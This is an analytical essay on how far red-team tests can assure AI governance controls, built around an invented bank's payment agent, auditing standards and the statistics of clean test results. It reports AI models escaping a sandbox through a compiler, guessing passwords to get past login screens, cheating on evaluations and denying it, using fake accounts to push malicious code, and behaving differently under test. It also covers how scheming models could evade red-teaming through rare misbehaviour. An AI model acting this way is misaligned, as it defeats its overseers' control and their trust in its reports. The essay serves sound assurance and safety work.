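# What Red-Team Tests Can and Cannot Assure About Governance Controls

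## What is being assured, and what does a red-team test observe?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have safeguards such as filtering the messages that reach an AI system, having a person approve its larger decisions, monitoring what it does, and keeping a plan for when something goes wrong. Auditors and security engineers call each of these a control, which is a technical, human or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a specified harm. An organisation's governance programme is the set of policies, roles, processes and controls it uses to manage the risks of its AI systems. Customers, regulators and directors mostly cannot watch the controls at work, so they look for assurance. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim is true, given to someone who relies on that confidence.

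One way to get that confidence is a red-team test, an authorised attempt to defeat a system or its controls by acting as an adversary would. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University traces the name to Cold War military simulations in the United States, where red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and AI developers borrowed it from them. Some people now go further and hold that attack is the only real test, so nobody can vouch for a governance control until someone has attacked it with the methods real attackers use.

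Whether a red-team test can provide assurance depends largely on the claim being assured. "Our AI is well governed" is too vague to be false, so no evidence can support it. Someone could check the claim "Between January and June, no payment above £10,000 left the bank without a trained employee checking it", because it names a control, a harm and a period.

### A bank with five controls

Take an invented bank with an AI agent, meaning a program built on a large language model that can take actions as well as write text. The agent handles payment requests. It reads emails and invoices from suppliers, compares them with the bank's records and prepares the transfers. The bank keeps five controls around it:

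- An input filter blocks incoming messages that carry hidden instructions to the agent.
- An employee must approve any payment above £10,000.
- Activity monitoring records what the agent does and alerts staff to unusual payments.
- An incident procedure lays down who stops the agent, who tries to recall the money and whom the bank must inform.
- Every quarter the board reviews the risks, looking at losses, alerts and changes in how staff use the agent, and decides whether the limits and the staffing still fit.

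The filter and the approval rule are meant to prevent a fraudulent payment, the monitoring to detect one, and the incident procedure to limit the damage. The board's review affects fraud only indirectly, by keeping the other four controls in working order.

Each of these can fail in two ways, and financial auditors have the clearest terms for them. The terms come from *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing American companies' controls over financial reporting. Design effectiveness is whether a control would meet its objective if it worked as designed. Operating effectiveness is whether it did work as designed throughout a stated period. The auditor also has to ask whether the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do so.

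Suppose the bank's approval rule applies to each payment separately. A fraudster who wants £60,000 sends eight invoices for £7,500, and the agent pays them all without any employee seeing them. Everyone followed the rule every time, so the control operated flawlessly despite its bad design.

Now suppose the bank fixes the rule so that it catches the trick by adding up all payments to one supplier over thirty days. But the approver finds 200 requests in the queue every Friday and clicks through them unread, and another £60,000 goes out with a proper approval attached. This time the rule is sound, but the approver isn't applying it. The bank loses the same sum in both cases, yet the first calls for a new rule and the second for more staff or a shorter queue. A red team that gets the money out has to reconstruct how it did so before anyone can say whether the rule or the approval process failed.

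### What the different methods observe

A red-team test is one of several ways to examine a control. The table compares five of them, with an invented finding for each.

| Method | What the tester does | What the tester might see at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Runs an automatic tool that looks for known weaknesses | The server behind the agent runs outdated software |
| Fixed benchmark | Feeds in a prepared set of inputs and counts the failures | The filter lets through 12 of 500 stock attack messages |
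| Penetration test | Tries to break into a defined system, usually within a short time | A forged invoice gets past the filter and the agent drafts the payment |
| Red-team test | Pursues an adversary's goal by any permitted route, often unannounced | A forged invoice and a phone call to a busy approver get £60,000 out, and the monitoring raises an alert that nobody reads |
| Document audit | Reads policies, logs and records, and questions staff about them | Of 40 payments above £10,000, two carry no approval |

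In practice the boundaries between these services are unclear, and the people who sell them have an interest in keeping them unclear. Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016), in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, interviewed 54 providers, clients and coordinating bodies, mainly in the United Kingdom, and described a market in which clients received ambiguous and inconsistent services. There was open disagreement about how much manual work turns a scan into a penetration test. Long penetration tests that allowed more freedom of action, such as deceiving staff or entering the building, were often called red-team exercises. Clients bought all of these services for much the same reason, to have evidence that their controls worked.

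*CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as "a method for gaining assurance in the security of an IT system" by trying to break some or all of the system's defences, "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". NCSC compares this to a visit to the doctor, who may find high blood pressure in time to treat it. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a glossary entry for software testers, repeats the definition but compares the test to a financial audit, which checks that the finance team's own daily work is good enough. In the first comparison, the tester examines the system, while in the second the tester examines the organisation's own process for finding and fixing weaknesses, so an unexpected hole matters mainly as a sign that this process missed it.

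A red-team test involves people who do not know that a test is under way. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a rulebook for attacking banks and other financial firms with their consent, distinguishes such tests from penetration tests, which it describes as giving a useful picture of technical and configuration flaws, often in one isolated system. A TIBER test targets staff, processes and technology together, on live systems, and the firm's defenders are told only afterwards. It can therefore show whether anyone notices the intrusion and what they do next, which a benchmark of the input filter cannot.

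The term is used more loosely in AI. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by getting them to state a wrong answer to a sum or give away a fake credit card number. The event was called red-teaming, though CSET reports that some experts thought it closer to stress-testing software. Participants in a later workshop, which CSET (2025) summarised, generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some dissented, and acknowledged that the field had no settled best practice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) is firmer in treating imitation of an adversary as the defining feature. It argues that a team that attacks only the AI model does not do this, since a real attacker goes for the weakest part of the system, whether or not that part is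 AI. This definition is more useful for governance controls because most of the bank's controls are outside the model.

A document audit and a red-team test each provide evidence that the other does not. The PCAOB ranks audit methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own. An auditor who re-performs forty approvals from the last six months learns how the control worked on ordinary days when, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to get around it. A red team learns how the control works over a few weeks, at times the team chooses, while someone is trying hard to get around it.

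### How a red-team test runs

The test begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access, skill, time and aim. For the bank, it might describe a fraudster who can send emails and invoices, has no login, has two months and wants money sent to an account abroad. AI teams often seem to skip this step. Sinha and colleagues classified 99 papers on AI red teams by the stages they covered, and none reported any work before the engagement began. The ECB has an outside intelligence firm study the target and write at least three attack scenarios, which together target the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information.

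The scope then sets which systems the team may target and what counts as reaching them. Under TIBER, the tested firm sets at least one "flag" for each system in scope. At the bank, a sensible flag would be a payment above £10,000, released without approval, to an account the red team controls. If the bank put only the language model in scope and left out the filter and the approver, it would learn about the model but very little about its controls. According to CSET, most AI exercises are this narrow and miss failures that arise when a model exchanges data with other services. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) likewise says that a well-tested model rented from an outside provider does not make the system around it secure. The scope also sets how much the testers know beforehand and whether they work on the live system or a copy.

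The rules of engagement set out what the team may do, who knows about the test and who can stop it. They also give the testers legal protection and specify when and to whom they may disclose a weakness. The ECB wants contracts to prohibit blackmail and threatening or bribing employees, and it lets a small control team inside the firm halt the test at any time. These rules are reasonable, but criminals do not follow them, so such a test will never find an approver who would take a bribe.

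The team then begins active testing, which the ECB requires to last at least twelve weeks. The ECB also expects testers to improvise when a route is blocked. For systems built on language models, the Japan AI Safety Institute describes attacking in stages. Testers first try single inputs to find out which attacks work on the model. They then combine the successful ones into a procedure, run it against the whole system and adjust it based on the system's responses. Automated tools help with the first stage because they can run known attacks quickly and repeatably, but they rarely go beyond the attacks they were given.

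A team that gets stuck may receive a "leg-up", such as a login that a patient criminal could have obtained in time. This saves weeks but changes what the result means. If the bank switched off the input filter to let the testers through, what they do afterwards is evidence about the approval rule and the monitoring but not about the filter. The ECB therefore wants every leg-up logged.

The result of a red-team test depends on what counts as a successful attack. If an agent drafts a fraudulent payment, the filter has failed, but the whole chain of controls has failed only if the money leaves. Repetition also matters, because a language model may answer the same input differently each time, so an attack that fails once can succeed later. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to set clear criteria for success and choose a number of repetitions to match. The share of attempts that defeat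 the control is the attack success rate. Human experts have to check the successes that automatic tools report, since many are false.

Under the Japanese guide, the report covers the preconditions, the entry routes and the scenarios the team tried. For each success, it also includes the actual inputs and responses, the reason for counting it as a success, and whether the system's operator noticed. Under TIBER, the defenders write their own account, and the two sides then replay the attack together. The ECB says explicitly that nobody passes or fails. At the end, an official signs an attestation confirming that the test followed the framework, not that the bank kept the attackers out.

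Repair and retest come last. Testing alone does not make the bank safer, since a red team, as CSET puts it, only attempts to measure security. Repair is harder for AI than for most software. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so the bank may have to add a protective layer around the agent instead of patching the fault. To confirm the repair, the Japan AI Safety Institute allows a check of the settings, a review of documents or, if necessary, another attack, but only another attack shows how the repaired control performs under pressure. The Institute also recommends testing again periodically after release. The ECB, taking cost into account, treats one test every three years as normal, which is a long time in the life of an AI agent.

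### Three readings of the claim

People who say that controls need adversarial testing can mean three things. The first is that such testing is useful for assurance, because it gives the bank evidence about a control that it did not have before. The second is that it is sufficient, so that if a competent team attacks the approval rule and fails, that is enough to justify confidence in the rule. The third is that it is necessary, so that no quantity of logs, inspections and reviews is enough without an attack. The word "only" expresses the third meaning, which does not imply the second, just as passing an eye test is necessary for a driving licence in many countries but not sufficient.

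People easily confuse these readings in practice. CSET observes that when a developer promises to red-team a model for safety, listeners tend to hear an assurance that the model will be safe, and so treat a useful measurement as a sufficient one. The Japan AI Safety Institute rejects this inference, warning that even if every attack in an exercise fails, that does not guarantee that real attackers will fail too.

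The view that assurance requires red-team testing is more plausible, at least for some claims. The ECB comes close to this view when it explains why banks need more than penetration tests. It says testing has to become more sophisticated and draw on specific threat intelligence to give appropriate assurance that critical functions can withstand skilled, well-funded and persistent attackers. The ECB's point is about withstanding attackers, as is the claim "The filter stops hidden instructions from a determined fraudster". It is hard to see how one would support that claim without trying some hidden instructions on the filter. But the minutes may well be enough to settle a claim that involves no attacker, such as "The board met every quarter and went through the loss figures".

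## What follows when an attack succeeds, and what follows when none does?

Suppose the bank hires a red team, and in the seventh week the team uses a forged invoice and a phone call to a tired approver to move £60,000 into an account it controls. This disproves any claim that the bank's controls could not be defeated, however many other attacks fail. If a second bank runs the same test for twelve weeks and loses no money, its directors can't conclude that their controls cannot be defeated, because an attack in the thirteenth week might have succeeded.

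### What a breach proves

A bank's board is more likely to claim that its controls keep fraud losses at a level the bank can accept than that the controls are unbeatable. One breach does not refute the claim about losses, because even controls that stop 99 frauds in 100 let one through. The bank needs to know more about the breach before counting it as evidence against that claim.

After an attack succeeds, one thing to find out is whether it works again. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a consultancy's guide, argues that most of what firms sell as AI red teaming is a set of screenshots, each showing that a prompt worked once, on one build, under unrecorded conditions. Nobody can rerun such an attack to check whether a repair holds. Because a language model's answers vary, a single success also doesn't show whether the attack works every time or once in a thousand attempts.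 An attack that works once in a thousand attempts is useful to a fraudster who can send invoices all day unnoticed, but of little use to one who gets a single try before the monitoring locks the account.

The bank also has to be sure that it has correctly judged whether a breach occurred. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test of whether Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, would cheat on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. The grader marked some runs as cheating. Relying on the model's own description of its work, peralice at first took these for grader errors and nearly threw them out. But the numbers in the model's code differed from those in its description, and the grader was right that the model had cheated.

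The importance of a breach also depends on how much harm it could do. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an incident at an outside partner that was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from everything else. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it sent code that, when compiled, fetched files it should not have been able to reach. In theory, the same route could have run any code. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model had not hidden what it did, changed nothing outside the test and used no hacking techniques such as faked credentials. The incident disproves the claim "This sandbox keeps the model in" but is much weaker evidence against the claim "This model is unlikely to cause serious harm". Anthropic was judging its own product, though the partner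 also called the incident a borderline case.

The cost of a first theft can make an attack look less attractive to a real fraudster than it is. Suppose four specialists at £1,000 a day each take seven weeks to steal £60,000. Their labour costs £140,000, more than they steal, but most of it goes on finding the method. If repeating the theft takes only an afternoon, the attacker is in profit by the third. The bank should therefore ask the team what it would cost to repeat the attack and whether someone less skilled could do it using the same method.

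Sometimes one breach is enough to show that a control does not keep the risk tolerable. Anyone could get round the bank's original approval rule, for instance, by splitting one invoice into eight, which needs no skill, costs nothing and works every time.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

A remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra has made software testers familiar with the difference between what a success and a failure can prove. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, he wrote that testing a program may reveal "the presence of bugs" but can never establish that there are none. Dijkstra drew this conclusion, which people now quote as a proverb, from a calculation.

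Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform practically none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which few they would ask for. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, putting numbers in and checking what comes out, can only take a sample and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to argue from how the circuit was built.

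The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out exceptions, which Dijkstra knew. If a function has a finite set of inputs and a test tries them all, the test can prove the absence of bugs for those inputs. Parts of the bank's controls can be tested this way. If the payment software compares an amount with £10,000, a computer can try all ten million amounts from a penny to £100,000 and show that the comparison is right for each one. The input filter cannot feasibly be tested this way, because even a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10<sup>30</sup> ten-word messages.

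A fraudster makes the problem worse than it was for Dijkstra, because a fraudster looks for the untested case and, after finding it, uses it every time. Ordinary users hit a faulty multiplication only by accident, so a fault in a tiny fraction of cases may never matter.

### Why opening the box does not bring certainty

Dijkstra's advice to reason from structure has produced impressive results, including mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, but attackers have broken systems that had such proofs. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives nine reasons why, in three groups.

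The first group concerns the difficulty of defining "secure". Some requirements are unknown until someone violates them. Google's Markup tool for Android phones left the cropped part of a picture in the file, so someone who cropped the number out of a picture of a credit card before sharing it might have shared the number too. Researchers pointed this out in 2023, five years after the tool came out. Even a known requirement has to be made precise enough to check, and the precise version may cover less than the original. The operating system core seL4 came with a proof of confidentiality that took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in how long the processor took. One can add a rule that timing must not reveal secrets, but making that rule checkable means listing the processor features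 that could leak them, and that list keeps growing.

A second group comes from reasoning about a model of a system instead of the system itself:

- The model rests on assumptions. Researchers found nine of them behind two designs with security proofs, and showed that an attacker could exploit every one.
- The model leaves out detail. The SHA-3 algorithm for fingerprinting data is sound, but the most widely used program that implements it contained an ordinary memory error that let attackers bypass its security.
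- Many methods look at only some of the system's behaviour. Automatic testing with unusual inputs ran for years on Suricata, a program that detects intrusions, and missed a one-line division by zero that a person later found by reading the code.
- Some questions have no general method of solution at all. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about what programs do.

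The remaining reasons are social. Every guarantee depends on trusting something else, such as the compiler or the checking tool, which could be faulty. Security also depends on incentives, and the people involved want other things too, such as speed and low cost.

Böhme concludes that we must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large software system. The evidence, a series of failed guarantees, makes this assumption prudent but does not prove it for any particular system, and Böhme does not claim that the theory is final. Even if a flaw exists, it may never be found, or finding it may take more resources than it is worth. The practical advice is to look for a breach, repair both the system and the method that failed to catch the breach, and then look for the next one. This aim is more modest than a guarantee, but it at least avoids the unfalsifiable security claims that Herley and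 Van Oorschot, whom Böhme cites, object to.

### The argument from a clean result

If neither testing nor proof can guarantee that a control holds, the second bank may still have learned something from its twelve quiet weeks. Written out in full, its reasoning would go like this:

1. The attacks covered the threat model.
2. The team's effort and skill matched those of a real attacker.
3. The people or tools scoring the attempts would have noticed a breach.
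4. The tested system is the one in use.
5. The system did not behave differently because it was being tested.
6. No attempt defeated the control.
7. Therefore a real attacker of the kind in the threat model would probably fail too.

The absence of a breach establishes only line 6. The bank needs separate evidence for each of the five premises above it. If a report contains only the finding "no successful attacks", its readers have to take all five on trust.

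**Coverage.** The bank's threat model describes a fraudster who can send emails and invoices. Such a fraudster could write invoices in Portuguese, exchange forty friendly emails before demanding money, or send messages through a supplier's own AI agent. A team that tried a few hundred invoices in English has covered very little of this. Anthropic lists similar gaps in its automated audit of Mythos 5.1, in which another model ran about 4,100 sessions drawn from some 2,100 scenarios. Most sessions were in English, few were very long, and the investigating model played the part of any other agents. Anthropic says full coverage is impossible. The threat model may also be too narrow, as it would have been for anyone who tested Google's cropping tool without thinking of the leftover data. In that case, line 7 will be true of the wrong attacker even if the attacks cover the threat model completely.

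Anthropic has also described a check that failed partly because the attackers were too weak. It trains models in practice environments, including simulated computers with a screen and mouse, and first tests these for loopholes that would let a model earn credit without doing the task. Several computer environments passed this check. During training, Mythos 5.1 then encountered login screens in them without having been given a password, and in some attempts it guessed common passwords or created new access keys to get past the screen. A later audit flagged about half of the computer environments as encouraging such hacks or leaving room for them. Anthropic blamed the miss partly on having tested with older, less capable models, and partly on not rechecking old environments after improving its procedure. It also found that weaker models caught more of the loopholes when given much more computing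 time and better instructions, so extra effort can make up for some missing skill. The effect of the attacker's strength varies a good deal between defences.

A test can report no successful attacks because its scoring failed to detect them. Böhme notes that software testing tools often rely on a separate program to flag dangerous behaviour, and a bug in that program can hide the flaws the test was meant to find. AI models add another difficulty because their accounts of what they did may be false. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A scorer who relied on the models' answers would have recorded most of them as not cheating.

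In the sandbox incident, an earlier breach had apparently gone unnoticed. After catching Fable 5.1, the partner searched its old records and found that the earlier model Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. The bank could similarly miss a breach if it closes its count on Friday afternoon and a fraudulent payment approved that day leaves on Monday. One remedy is a positive control, which means running the same scoring on a system known to have the weakness and checking whether the breach shows up.

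### The system that was tested and the system in use

Software changes while people are testing it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. The observations dated from 23 September, nearly seven weeks earlier, and concerned an early snapshot. METR disclosed this and pointed readers to a newer assessment. It was measuring the model's capabilities rather than attacking a control, but anyone who red-teams a model before release faces the same gap between testing and release.

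Safeguards can also change just after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. By 11 June it included a note that the card's previous version had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. This suggests that a test of those safeguards on release day could have been out of date by the end of the week.

The tested system may deliberately differ from the real one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company tested the model's behavior as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. That mismatch does little to undermine a clean result, since an attack that fails against the bare model will probably fail against the model with more protection. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because the missing safeguards might have stopped it. If the bank instead tests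 the agent with *extra* protection, such as an approver who has just taken a fraud course, a clean result is little evidence that the attack would fail under ordinary conditions.

Repairs create a version of the same problem. The partner fixed its sandbox before running another model, Claude Opus 5, on the test. Opus 5 therefore has no recorded failure on that weakness, but Anthropic notes that it has no evidence of what the model would have done in the original situation.

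Many kinds of change are relevant for the bank. The company that supplies the model may replace it with a new version, an employee may reword the agent's instructions to fix an unrelated complaint, or the most suspicious approver may retire. Each attack in the twelve-week test is evidence about the configuration on the day it took place. To keep relying on the result, the bank has to record what has changed since and judge whether each change could have made an attack easier.

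### Systems that recognise a test

People often behave better when an inspector is in the building, which is one reason to keep a red-team test secret from the staff it targets. A line of code that compares an amount with £10,000 cannot do this, so the fifth premise needs almost no support for that control. The premise does need support when the control is an AI agent or a filter that runs on a language model. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. Whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it does so without being asked, and whether it then acts differently are separate questions.

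There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of AI tests and 333 of real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family, and developers have since released several more capable models.

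A lab called Neo Research found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect safety tests (Constantin 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow 2026) reports that these models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. To find out what a model does notice unprompted, testers search the reasoning that many models write before they answer for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". But Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that such remarks are a poor guide. In the internal activity of all six openly available models they examined,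 they found a pattern that separated tests from real conversations better than chance. Yet on questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal pattern on a given question hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. So a red team cannot conclude from the absence of such remarks in its logs that the agent took the attacks for real.

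The evidence on whether models act differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as they otherwise would, and work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on it varied independently. Other researchers have altered the internal patterns directly and found that safety-related behaviour changed, though *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and even direction of the effect differed between models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. A model might behave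 well because someone is watching, but, as Li and colleagues point out, it might also behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. The direction matters to the bank because, in the second case, a breach during the test would exaggerate the danger.

In one experiment with the newest models, peralice added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than any other model across peralice's whole set of trap tasks, about 10% of the time against roughly 30% for the next best. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws and was not built as a trap. The experiment with the added line took two days and covered one environment, and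 peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a red team that tests Fable 5.2 with obviously artificial scenarios will underestimate how often it misbehaves.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 suggest the same but are not conclusive. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a measurement based on the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape some concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. The 43% could include cases where the model declined to steal and cases where it only wrote a shorter email.

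This uncertainty has already made results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models noticed the evaluation. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because it remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable. Declining seems to me the right response when the fifth premise is in serious doubt and nobody can repair it in time.

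Testers can address this problem by making the test environment more convincing, since inconsistent data or odd replies from a tool may give a test away. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how recognisable each test is and reporting that figure beside the result. Researchers with access to a model's internals have also suppressed its recognition of a test, so that it behaved as it did with real users, but they had specially trained that model to behave differently under test. Developers can also monitor real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI, besides running fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use and uses automated auditors to look for misbehaviour.

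### If the model wants to pass

The worst case for the fifth premise is a scheming model, one that deliberately tries to get round its developer's safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that a clean red-team result does little to rule out scheming. The paper uses "behavioural red-teaming" to mean searching hard for situations in which the model does something very bad, then releasing the model if the search finds nothing alarming.

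Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, and wants a procedure that blocks 95% of scheming models but only 10% of innocent ones. An innocent model would pass 90% of the time and a scheming one 5% of the time, so a pass would be 18 times as likely from an innocent model. Redwood rounds this ratio, called a Bayes factor, to 20. A pass would lower the developer's estimate from 20% to about 1.4%. Redwood thinks that behavioural red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, which would lower the estimate only to about 11%, and that even a factor of 10 would be very hard to reach.

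The factor is so low because a capable schemer has easy ways to pass. It could misbehave only in situations that no tester could plausibly have made up, for example after reading a very long working session full of research published since its training. Or it could misbehave very rarely, which works even if it cannot tell a test from real use. Redwood guesses that a developer can test about 0.1% as many inputs as the model will meet in use. If the bank's agent will handle ten million messages, the bank could test it on 10,000. An agent that misbehaves on one message in a million would have about a 1% chance of being caught in the test, and would then misbehave about ten times in use.

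Searching harder does not solve the problem, because current models have so many weak spots that a determined search will make even a harmless one do something terrible. The developer will then not know whether it has exposed a scheming model or confused a harmless one. Training the model on such attacks may teach it to recognise them. Redwood also worries about who interprets the results, since a developer that wants to release its model can read ambiguous findings in its own favour.

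Several replies are possible, and Redwood makes some of them itself. Early schemers may be careless and fall for simple traps, so the search is worth some effort. Rare misbehaviour is a poor strategy for a model that will get only a handful of chances to do harm. And a red team that keeps testing during real use does not have to fake the surroundings as convincingly.

Anthropic has tested whether its models could carry out the strategy of rare misbehaviour. It told them to take a certain action 1% of the time and sampled each setting 4,000 times. The models sometimes took the action when the prompt supplied a random string or spelled out a procedure for making one, but none ever did when they had to find their own source of randomness. This is only partly reassuring about those models. Anthropic points out that a model that aims for 1% and falls short would still act occasionally, and would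 be harder to catch with a test of fixed size. Redwood had also noted that a schemer does not need a well-defined random procedure, because it can choose its moments arbitrarily and inconsistently as long as they are rare enough.

Another reply is that the required factor of 20 depends on the starting suspicion. Someone who starts at 2% needs only a factor of 2 to get to 1%. But the low starting figure would need its own evidence, from a source other than red-teaming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It gives four grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: the company's assessment of the models, and its experience with earlier models, with deliberately adversarial training, and with the particular training that the models received. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company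 believes. If so, more than one of the four grounds may be weaker, since much of what a company knows about its earlier models presumably also comes from tests.

This argument does not undermine most of the bank's controls. It applies to claims about what the agent is disposed to do, such as "The agent will never help a fraudster". It is much weaker against "No payment above £10,000 leaves without an employee's approval", provided that the payment software enforces the rule and the agent cannot change it. A scheming agent would have to attack that control as any other adversary would, and the bank can test the control by having a red team play the agent.

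### The most a clean result can support

In practice nobody establishes all five premises with certainty. Dijkstra observed that if each of a program's N parts is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability roughly *p*<sup>N</sup>. Likewise, if the five premises are independent and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 59%. If one failed, the conclusion could still be true, but the test would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

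If the second bank does have good evidence for every one of them, it can say that an attacker would probably fail to get an unapproved payment above £10,000 past this version of the controls. This applies only to attackers who have the access described in the threat model, have no more skill or time than the red team had, and use methods like those the team tried. How confident the bank can be depends on how many separate attempts the team made and how alike they were. To say that its fraud losses will be tolerable, the bank would also need to know how often attackers target it, how many of them are better than the red team, and how much money they take when they get through.

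## How much evidence is a clean result, in numbers?

Suppose the second bank's red team also sends the input filter 520 messages carrying hidden instructions, and the filter blocks them all. Even if all five premises of the bank's argument hold, so that the messages resemble a real fraudster's, the scoring works and nothing has changed since the test, the filter could still let some such messages through. A filter that misses one in a thousand would have a 59% chance of blocking all 520.

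### The rule of three

To find out how leaky the filter could be, call the chance that one message gets through *p*. Assume for now that *p* is the same for every message and that no message affects the next. The filter then blocks all of *n* messages with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A filter that leaked 1% of messages would block 520 in a row only 0.5% of the time, so the clean result makes a leak of that size hard to believe. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is

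*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 520 messages this comes to 0.57%, or about one in 174. Statisticians call it a 95% upper confidence bound. Someone who uses this method on one filter after another will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. This does not necessarily mean that the true rate for this filter has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what else the bank knows about the filter.

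The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. For 520 messages, this approximation gives 0.58%. Medical researchers call it the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, recommends the rule only for samples above 30. For a sample of five, it gives 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%. Replacing the 0.05 in the exact formula gives the bound for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for 520 messages rises to 0.88%.

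### One attempt and one attacker

A fraudster whose first message fails will usually send another. A fraudster who makes *N* independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At a rate of 0.57% per attempt, 1,000 attempts succeed at least once 99.7% of the time. A filter that blocked all 520 test messages could therefore still let through almost every persistent fraudster. The 0.57% rate is the worst case compatible with the test, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

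To keep that attacker's chance below 5%, the filter would have to leak fewer than about one message in 19,500. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 58,400 clean trials, or roughly 58 for every attempt the attacker will get.

| Clean trials | Upper bound for one attempt | For an attacker with 10 attempts | For an attacker with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | 40% | over 99.9% |
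| 520 | 0.57% | 5.6% | 99.7% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 5% |

The bank can therefore gain as much by limiting attempts as by testing more. If the monitoring locks out a sender after ten blocked messages, about 584 clean trials are enough evidence that the sender has less than a 5% chance of getting a message through. But this works only if a locked-out fraudster can't come back under a new email address, which the bank would have to test separately.

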